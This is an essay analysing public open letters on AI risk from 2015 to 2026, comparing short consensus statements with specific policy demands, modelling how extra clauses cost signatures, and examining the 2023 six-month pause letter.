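# Short consensus statements and specific policy demands in public warnings about AI risk

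## What choice do the authors of an AI risk statement face?

An open letter on AI risk is a signed public warning about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). The authors address it to governments, AI companies or the public, and usually post it on a website where more people can sign. Researchers, nonprofits and company employees have published a series of these letters since 2015. Some are a single sentence, while others set out detailed policies.

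People drafting a public statement about AI risk have to decide how much to ask for. People who disagree about almost all AI policy may still sign a sentence saying that the danger is serious, but that sentence gives a minister nothing to enact. If the drafters add a specific demand, such as a spending rule or a ban, the minister knows what they want, but some of their supporters have a reason not to sign.

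Two American nonprofits organized the best-known letters. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023 and verified signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The Future of Life Institute organized the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

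The signers come from varied backgrounds. Signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a US congressman and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced that clergy, artists and Prince Harry had signed the 2025 call. Organizations sometimes sign alongside individuals, as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders did with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

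"Extinction risk from AI" is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual explanation is loss of control, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes as possible futures in which society can no longer restrain AI systems that plan and act on their own. Experts disagree widely about the odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Opinion also changes over time. In 2024 the interim report found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind. By September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers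 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### A ladder of content

The possible contents of a letter run from a worry to an instruction. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Rung | Example | What someone could check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concern | "We fear that advanced AI could end human life." | Nothing |
| Priority | "Preventing an AI catastrophe deserves as much effort as preventing a world war." | Very roughly, whether effort rises |
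| Process | "The United States and China should open talks on controlling advanced AI." | Whether the talks take place |
| Outcome | "No one should run an AI system that its operators cannot switch off." | Whether such systems exist, however governments prevent them |
| Named measure | "Each frontier AI company should give government inspectors 60 days to test a new model before release." | Whether each company did it |

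A *minimal statement* expresses a concern or calls for it to be a priority, in one or a few sentences, and leaves policy open. A *procedural demand* calls on governments or companies to negotiate, prepare or build something, without specifying its content. A *specific demand* names a measure whose implementation can be checked. A demand for an outcome falls between a procedural and a specific demand, because it sets the goal but lets others decide how to reach it.

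Real letters fall at most of these levels. The 2023 extinction statement combines a concern with a priority. In July 2026, the employees made a procedural demand. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries called for specific measures, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They want companies to initially keep models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks, and an international body to keep a registry of serious security incidents.

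People can support a specific policy demand without sharing the broader concern behind it. Someone worried about ordinary hacking, for example, could support an incident registry and still think talk of extinction absurd. Drafters who demand the policy without mentioning extinction may therefore keep a few supporters who would reject a milder-sounding statement of concern.

### What organizers use a statement for

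One purpose of an AI risk statement is to show that concern is widespread. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts take the gravest risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A statement that expresses concern or calls reducing the risk a priority is enough for this, because the new information is who signed. How much a statement must ask for depends on which belief its organizers want to publicize. Ishual and colleagues, in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, also wanted a sentence that ordinary people could remember and repeat, but they hoped to make it known that many safety researchers favor a ban, which an expression of worry could not show.

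Organizers may instead want to set an agenda by getting officials to take up a subject they would otherwise leave alone. A priority can do this while the subject is still unfamiliar. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, hoped the 2023 sentence would inspire "additional thought on policies". Once officials are paying attention, they need a next step, and the process rung supplies one.

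A statement meant to guide a law needs more detail. A legislator has to know who must do what, and by when, so the text should specify at least an outcome and preferably a named measure. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks a public statement is the wrong place for this detail. Many people asked him why the 2025 call did not define its terms as carefully as a law would. He replied in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that the wording of laws should come later, once the political will exists. Using separate texts for agenda-setting and lawmaking is reasonable as long as somebody does write the second one.

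The most demanding purpose of a statement is to bind its signers. This requires a specific measure and signers with the power to carry it out. Hinton, for example, can call for isolating OpenAI's models but has no power to do it. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that they could carry out. The accord was voluntary and, as Reuters noted, had no formal enforcement mechanism. The October researchers argued a month later that voluntary commitments were not enough.

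### How many signers does a clause cost?

Each clause in a letter is a claim or a demand that a possible signer could reject. If 90% of 1,000 possible signers accept each clause, their opinions on different clauses are independent, and nobody signs without accepting every clause, then a letter with *n* clauses gets 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ signers. That is 900 signers for one clause, about 478 for seven and about 42 for thirty, so the number halves with every six or seven clauses added.

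The 90% is an assumption, but it can be compared with survey results. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices that leading AI companies might adopt. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice, 4.6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know. If signers must actively agree with every clause, the rate is 85.2%, and 8 in 1,000 people would sign a thirty-clause letter. If they only have to not disagree, the rate is 95.4%, and 243 in 1,000 would sign.

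| Clauses | Independent, 90% | Independent, 85.2% | Independent, 95.4% | Two camps, 99% and 81% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 | 852 | 954 | 900 |
| 7 | 478 | 326 | 719 | 580 |
| 30 | 42 | 8 | 243 | 371 |

The last column drops the assumption of independence. Suppose half of the 1,000 belong to a worried camp, whose members accept each clause with 99% probability, and the other half are doubters, who accept each with 81% probability. The average is still 90%. Thirty clauses now leave about 371 signers instead of 42, but 370 of them come from the worried camp. Correlated opinions let a long letter keep many more signers, but not the breadth of support that organizers of a consensus statement usually want.

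There is some evidence for such camps. In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field found two clusters of belief. People who expected AI to remain a controllable tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch a misbehaving system off. People who expected uncontrollable agents tended to reject both claims. Only a tenth of those invited answered, so the size of each camp is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues found only poorly separated groups among their own respondents, though 51 people may be too few to reveal clear ones. Perhaps the camps disagree about how dangerous AI is but much less about what a careful company should do.

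The model's strictest assumption is that a single objectionable clause loses a signer. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers of the March 2023 letter and got contributions from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, Benjamin Rosman, weighed the letter as a whole and said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe." If people sign as Rosman did, the single clause loses most of its advantage in the model. If each of the 1,000 will accept up to two objectionable clauses out of seven, the seven-clause letter gets about 974 signers, more than the single clause got under the strict rule.

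That result is too optimistic. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed only people who had signed, so their interviews don't show how many others read one sentence and decided not to sign. Ishual and colleagues collected reasons from people who agreed with a ban but declined to endorse it. Some objected to an ambiguous term, and some would have joined if the text had mentioned their own main concern. Others refused to back a permanent ban, although the statement did not mention permanence. A short text therefore does not remove every objection, because readers fill in what the drafters left out. Some signers also don't weigh up whether to sign. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) explained that he signed the July petition simply because he agreed with it.

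Other people refuse to sign when a letter is too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because it was "asking for too little". The simple model doesn't account for people like him, because in it a stronger demand can only reduce the number of signers. Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 think anything short of a prohibition is useless, and that half of the other 700 would accept a prohibition. A mild text would get 700 signers and a prohibition would get 650. The totals are close, but nearly half of the people who signed the prohibition would not have signed the mild text.

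Signers also watch one another. Ishual and colleagues expect each new name to make the next hesitant person more willing to sign, and Tegmark invites company employees to promise him privately that they will sign if some number of their colleagues do. If signers influence one another this way, a clause that puts off ten prominent people may lose the statement far more than ten signatures. Much of the work therefore comes before publication. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with 1,224 names, and Willison (2026) gave the figure as 1,324 a few days later. One reader of Ishual's post suggested that organizers ask the researchers they most want what they would be willing to sign, and only then write the text. In the model's terms, drafters can raise a clause's acceptance rate this way.

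### Length and specificity

A short statement can still be demanding. In the model, the number of clauses and the share of people who accept each one are separate quantities. A single clause that only 20% accept leaves 200 signers, about as many as fifteen clauses with 90% acceptance each. Specificity affects the acceptance rate. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their respondents agreed so readily because the practices were abstract, and that fewer would have agreed if each item had spelled out exactly how to do it.

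The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single 30-word sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". A reader could reject at least three things in that sentence, and the prohibition would end the declared project of several of the world's richest companies. By contrast, "Pacing the Frontier" is nearly 160 words long and requests only some preparation. Despite its drastic demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* its signers are the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter on AI safety. However, members of the public can sign it, so the total is little evidence of how much support it would get from a fixed pool of experts.

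Adding even a few words to an AI risk statement can lose signatures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the July petition is on the "Pareto frontier" of what a letter can say versus who will sign it, meaning that its drafters could not have said more without losing names. He would have liked the petition to say that society may need the option to stop, but he thinks the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures.

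Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, opposed the 2025 call for a prohibition, objecting that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", as quoted in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. But in July 2026 he signed the petition that was five times as long, saying that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary but that there had to be a plan for one.

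## How have the statements changed since 2015, and do shorter ones gather more signatures?

Dean Ball's two decisions are only one case. Since January 2015, organizers have collected signatures on texts ranging from one sentence to 23 principles, and comparing them is a larger but messier test of whether length matters.

### The two letters of 2015

The January 2015 letter came out of a private Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote that the meeting produced research priorities on technical, legal and economic problems. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is about 450 words long and very mild. Much of it describes recent successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and predicts large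 benefits. Its strongest word for danger is "pitfalls". The signers recommend "expanded research" on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They ask nothing of governments and never mention extinction or superintelligence.

The organizers put the detail in an attachment, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which gives ten journal pages of examples of useful research and is explicitly not a complete list. Signers of the letter agreed that such research was worth doing, but did not have to approve every item. Under the clause model, the attachment probably deterred very few people from signing.

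Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed, along with Hinton, Bengio and the three founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky later found the 2023 pause letter too weak to sign, though this request was much weaker. Elon Musk, another signer, responded quickly, announcing $10 million on 15 January for research grants to carry out the request, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

In July the researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which asks for a ban on autonomous weapons. The signers count an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet preset criteria as an autonomous weapon, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone. They argue that these weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power develops them the others will follow, and terrorists and warlords will eventually get them on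 the black market. They also compare AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and say AI researchers don't want these weapons to cause a public backlash against their field.

The letter ends by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". On the ladder of content this is an outcome, because the signers don't say who would enforce the ban or how much human control is "meaningful". Governments had met in Geneva that April to discuss such weapons, and Walsh hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM (2015).

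The same organization hosted the research letter and the ban letter in the same year, and they are almost equally long, at about 450 and 430 words. The research letter has 11,251 signatures and the ban letter has 34,378, but most people who signed the ban letter were not specialists. Stop Killer Robots (2015) counted 2,981 AI or robotics researchers among 20,171 signers.

### How the Asilomar conference chose its wording

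In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and this time the attendees voted on the text. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organizers gathered published views on how to manage AI, looked for overlap and drafted a list of principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed attendees and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups wrote new principles and reworked old ones, sometimes producing several competing versions. The organizers then polled all the attendees on each version and kept only those that at least 90% supported, which left 23 principles.

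The rule made it easy to block a principle, since eleven people in a room of 100 could do it. But it did not guarantee that many people would accept the whole list. If each principle had exactly 90% support and opinions were independent, only about 9 in 100 attendees would accept all 23. Actual support was probably higher, and some people signed despite reservations. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed although he was bothered by the principle against making strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

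A comparison with July 2015 suggests that the rule filtered out the call for a ban. The equivalent line in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still urging governments to start negotiating a treaty, the Future of Life Institute reported. None of the 23 principles has a deadline or a penalty, and others leave similar room for interpretation. AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and efforts to reduce catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact".

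Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the safety principle was hard to oppose: "Who can object to the safety one?" He was less happy with the word "commensurate", which could refer to how likely a harm is, how large it is or the two multiplied together. Each reading could lead to a different policy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, another participant, thought vagueness was useful at such an early stage. He told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways.

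Before the vote, the organizers had already narrowed the principles by looking for overlap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), small groups discussed which basic principles "we could all agree on". The organizers also chose whom to invite. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) refused to sign because the list did not require developers to disclose what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. Its only two principles on transparency are narrow and deal with explaining harms and court decisions. Hibbard had signed the January 2015 letter and the call for a weapons ban. The organizers had invited him to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, where he thought he could have argued for a stronger principle.

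Blue and Hogan (2024) make a broader version of this complaint in *Getting democracy wrong*. They argue that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build the technology set the terms of the debate and left the public to react. Whether or not this was intended, a 90% vote measures agreement only among those invited.

Nobody could enforce the principles, but other people used them. California adopted a resolution supporting all 23 as guiding values, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). Blue and Hogan point out that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted one of them, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", to help argue for a six-month pause.

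### Eleven years of statements

This table covers the main statements up to October 2026. The word counts include only each text's request or stated priority, because some letters surround it with several paragraphs of argument. The signature totals come from different dates, and some website counters are undated.

| Date | Statement | Words in the request | Rung | Who could sign | Signatures (date of count) |
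| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 2015 | Research priorities letter | 27 | Priority | Anyone | 11,251 (Sep 2026) |
| Jul 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | 25 | Outcome | Anyone | 34,378 (2024 or later) |
| Jan 2017 | Asilomar principles | About 530 | Mostly priority and outcome | Anyone | 5,720 (late 2025 or later) |
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | 23 | Named measure | Anyone | 31,810 (late 2025 or later) |
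| May 2023 | Extinction statement | 22 | Concern and priority | Experts and public figures | Hundreds (May 2023) |
| Sep 2025 | Call for red lines | About 25 | Process | Prominent figures and experts | Over 200 (Sep 2025) |
| Oct 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 30 | Outcome | Anyone | 134,015 (Sep 2026) |
| Jul 2026 | We Must Act Now | 36 | Process | Economists, AI researchers and others | Nearly 2,000 (15 Jul 2026) |
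| Jul 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 27 | Process | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 (2 Aug 2026) |
| By Oct 2026 | Team Human statement | 14 | Outcome | Anyone | – |
| Oct 2026 | Researchers' call for an international body | Several demands | Named measure | Researchers | About 400 (Oct 2026) |

Economists organized "We Must Act Now", an 88-word statement on how AI could transform the economy. It calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. *#TeamHuman* is a campaign by online video creators who call for a global AI slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers.

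### Does brevity predict signatures?

The table gives little support to the idea that shorter requests get more signatures. Apart from Asilomar and the October letter, every request is between 14 and 36 words long, so length varies little. Four of the texts that anyone could sign have requests of 23 to 30 words, and their signature totals range from 11,251 to 134,015. Asilomar fits the idea, since it is by far the longest of the open texts with a count and has the fewest signatures. The extinction statement, the shortest complete text in the table at 22 words, doesn't fit. It has only hundreds of signatures because its organizers wanted experts and public figures and checked who they were.

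Who is allowed to sign affects the number of signatures much more than length does. "Pacing the Frontier" has 1,324 signatures from employees, while the superintelligence statement, which is open to anyone, has 134,015, but the employees are a far larger share of the people who could have signed. The mix of signers also differs between open statements. When the weapons letter had 20,171 signers and Asilomar had 3,542, the weapons letter led by almost six to one overall, but by only about two and a half to one among AI and robotics researchers (2,981 to 1,200).

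Signature totals also depend on the date of the count. The January 2015 letter had just over 70 signers on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and nearly 7,000 by the time AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* later that year. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that the superintelligence statement began with more than 700. Its counter passed 71,390, then 106,385, and had reached 134,015 by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The counter showed the same number in September, so either people had stopped signing or it had stopped updating.

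Ranking the statements by their signatures at launch would give a different order. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others when the weapons letter came out, many times the superintelligence statement's first total. But a launch total mostly reflects how many people the organizers approached beforehand. Later growth depends on whether other people hear about the statement and can sign it. "We Must Act Now" went from just over 200 signers to nearly 2,000 in two days. "Pacing the Frontier", open only to employees, began with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. When Willison checked five days later, the total had grown by only about a sixth.

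Celebrities bring publicity, and Prince Harry and Richard Branson were among the first to sign the superintelligence statement. Team Human's creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, so even a huge number of signatures would reveal little about the appeal of its 14-word request. Fame can't explain all the differences, though, because Musk and Stephen Hawking signed all three of the early texts, which gathered between 5,720 and 34,378 signatures.

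Organizers also check signatures in different ways. The Future of Life Institute verified those on the weapons letter. On the Asilomar page, it asks people to write in if their names appear by mistake. Contacting each signer, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023, is practical for hundreds of people but much harder for 134,015.

Among letters on the Future of Life Institute's own website, the three that ask someone to stop or ban something have the most signatures, with 34,378, 31,810 and 134,015. The research letter has 11,251 and the Asilomar principles have 5,720. A 2024 letter from the institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, urged governments to address AI along with climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It has 2,672 signatures.

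This is the opposite of what the clause model predicts, but in the model everyone reads the text. On a public website, most people who would agree never see the letter, and many who see it don't bother to sign. A call for a ban may give people more reason to sign and journalists more reason to write about it. Six letters from one organizer are weak evidence, especially since public interest in AI was much higher after 2022. But interest did not change that much between January and July 2015, and the July letter, which called for a ban, got three times as many signatures as the January one.

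### Number, standing and range

A statement may not need many signers to carry authority. In a September 2024 letter covered by Fortune (2024), three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and about a dozen other scientists called on governments to cooperate on AI safeguards. The red lines call had ten Nobel laureates among just over 200 signers, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The superintelligence statement launched with more than three times as many signers but only five laureates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) listed sixteen laureates among its first 200 or so signers, though its organizers were economists and economics has its own Nobel prize.

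"We Must Act Now" also has the widest range of opinion among its signers. They include the liberal Paul Krugman and the conservative Niall Ferguson, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed this breadth to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. Bengio and LeCun both signed, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the*. The economist John Cochrane still objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

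A strong demand can also attract people from both the left and the right. The first signers of the superintelligence statement included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Progressive Democrats of America joined the Congress of Christian Leaders in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. A strong demand seems more likely to narrow the range of signers' views about AI than the range of their politics. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated could sign the economists' statement, but would have little reason to support a prohibition on superintelligence.

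### Have the demands grown?

The demands have moved back and forth between broad priorities and specific measures. Within six months in 2015, researchers went from calling for a priority to calling for a ban, which they dropped at Asilomar. The pause letter of March 2023 asked for a specific measure, but the extinction statement two months later returned to a priority. That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, asked for three specific US policies. The letter with The Elders then made milder demands. After the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, both July 2026 statements asked for preparation. In September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. By October, Team Human had publicly called for a slowdown and the researchers had published their detailed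 demands.

The weakest requests have become less common. The 2024 letter with The Elders is the last of these texts to ask only that leaders treat the danger as a priority. Every later text has asked governments or companies to at least negotiate or build something, perhaps because a statement of concern was no longer newsworthy.

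## What did the March 2023 letter gain and lose by demanding a six-month pause?

The March 2023 letter is a good test of a specific demand because its signers asked for a six-month pause, and by that September anyone could see whether companies had complied. The organizers explained their reasoning at launch, after six months and after a year. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signers during the six months.

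### The demand, clause by clause

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute mainly asks "all AI labs" to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter is dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote it with advice from experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and from the heads of several nonprofits. Other signers saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date.

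Although the letter called on "all AI labs" to pause, few could train such a model. The institute wrote that its call addressed "a very small pool of actors", which it did not name. Everyone else could continue their work, and companies could keep selling the systems they already had.

The letter did not define a measure of an AI system's power. In the FAQs, the institute suggested using the amount of computation used to train a model, so that a pause would cover training runs above some threshold. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, but in April the institute published an estimate that it was eight times the figure for the next largest model, Minerva. If the threshold had been GPT-4's own computation, OpenAI would have had to stop scaling up at once, while a competitor whose largest model was Minerva could still have used eight times as much computation on its next one.

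The signers asked for a pause of at least six months and set no maximum. They also wrote that developers should hold off on powerful systems until there is good reason to expect benefits and manageable risks, which could take far longer. By April the institute was describing a pause that would last until companies had protocols to ensure safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". That condition is harder to check than a six-month period because somebody has to judge whether the protocols are good enough.

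The signers called for a "public and verifiable" pause but didn't suggest a way to verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly, but didn't specify which governments should act, how soon or under what law.

The signers also wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Researchers would focus on making existing systems safer and more reliable, while developers would help policymakers develop seven kinds of governance, including new regulators and liability for harm.

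### What "Policymaking in the Pause" added

The letter only names these seven kinds of governance. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave governments seven recommendations that mostly follow the letter's list.

| In the letter | In "Policymaking in the Pause" |
| --- | --- |
| Auditing and certification | Accredited outside auditors must certify high-risk systems before anyone deploys them |
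| Tracking of powerful systems and computing power | Developers must complete a risk assessment before they get access to large amounts of specialized computing power |
| New regulators | National agencies with enforcement powers, which also keep records of safety incidents |
| Liability for harm | Developers of general-purpose systems are liable for harm even if they were not negligent |
| Watermarks to identify synthetic content and track leaked models | Mandatory watermarks in models, standards for tracing content, and laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves |
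| Public funding for safety research | Safety projects get at least 25% of the resources of any national AI lab |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No recommendation |

The paper also supplies some of the missing detail on verification. It proposes that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centers, and that software built into AI chips alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs. These systems would have taken time to build, so regulators could not have used them to police a pause that was supposed to start immediately.

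None of the paper's seven recommendations is the pause itself. The closest is the rule on computing power, which could block a reckless training run but would otherwise let companies continue. The institute admitted that governments might not carry out all seven in six months, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations. Like the research agenda attached to the January 2015 letter, the paper gave details that signers did not have to approve.

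### Did the organizers expect a pause?

At launch the institute wrote that its "central hope" was for companies to stop racing and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Tegmark recorded a podcast a few hours before publication. According to Madhav's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tegmark thought safety research was falling behind and saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to change course.

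Six months later, his emphasis was different. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but feared "being branded Luddite scaremongers". He told MIT Technology Review much the same, according to a copy of the interview in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*.

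Once the demand had failed, Tegmark had an obvious reason to say he never expected it to succeed. But he could have wanted a pause, thought it unlikely and still hoped that asking would do some good. Some evidence from the time suggests that the institute saw it this way. In its March FAQs, it wrote that the proposal could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signers, said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" (Mollman, 2023).

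Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, emphasized the policies more. "Our letter wasn't just a warning; it proposed policies," he said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In *The Pause Letter* (2024), written for the first anniversary, he called the proposed measures "more urgent than ever" and went through most of the governance list again. He did not say in either piece whether he had expected companies to comply.

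Tegmark's idea of a pause also changed. By September 2023 he wanted an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. He told The Guardian, as The Decoder reported, that agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause". The pause would then last until companies met the standards, so nobody would have to defend a particular number of months.

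### What the early signers wanted

Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signers for an MIT course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signer from MIT, whom they expected to be easier to reach. Of the 37 people who contributed, 21 spoke to them and the rest filled in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Most of the sample came from the hundreds of experts the institute had personally approached before publication, so it is weak evidence about the thousands who signed later on the website.

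The signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec had little hope of a pause, and few had signed because they agreed with most of the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most of the signers they spoke to did not share the fear of an AI apocalypse and worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the power of a few companies.

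The signatories also disagreed about the six-month pause itself. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed the letter, did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". James Koppel, a software researcher who also signed, thought nobody could safely develop a system more powerful than GPT-4.

The letter makes eleven demands: the pause, a government moratorium, audited protocols, a change in research priorities and seven kinds of governance. Under the strict clause model, people sign only if they accept every demand. If each demand independently had a 90% chance of acceptance, the model would predict 314 signers out of 1,000. The early signers signed because they wanted to get somebody's attention, and evidently didn't judge the letter demand by demand.

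Some had the companies in mind. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were thinking of governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

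This willingness to sign despite disagreement helped the letter gain signatures, but made them harder to interpret. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and 27,565 by 5 May. Many of the experts near the top of the list signed without supporting a six-month moratorium, so governments could infer much less about what the signatories wanted than the letter's specific demand suggested.

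The signature count also had problems. Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, nearly twice the institute's figure, perhaps because they included unverified names. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added false names. Some real signers publicly hedged their support. The institute replied that it did not think full consensus on such difficult issues was possible.

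### What each detail cost

Six months was too short for many of the people who most wanted AI companies to stop. A company might need longer than that to prepare its next big training run, in which case the pause would delay nothing. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving in the meantime, so the first model trained afterwards might be a bigger jump than it would otherwise have been. Yudkowsky and others refused to sign because they wanted much more. The institute conceded that the necessary work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would get it started. That is a fair answer to people who thought six months was too little time to write good rules, but it doesn't address the possibility that the companies would not have trained anything bigger in those months anyway.

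Others thought any pause would help competitors. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers, told CNN in May that he had not signed because people in China would not stop if Americans did. The institute had already replied that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. Tegmark said in the podcast that this is a "suicide race", not an arms race. In September he added that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on its own technology companies more than the United States had with its own. He thought the party would not let one of them build a superintelligence that could overthrow it.

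The objection that six months was too short conflicts with the objection that a pause would let competitors catch up. A two-year pause would have satisfied more of the people who found six months pointless, but the institute could no longer have told Hinton that the pause was too short for China to catch up. Any number would have put off one group or the other. A statement without a number avoids this problem but gives up the deadline.

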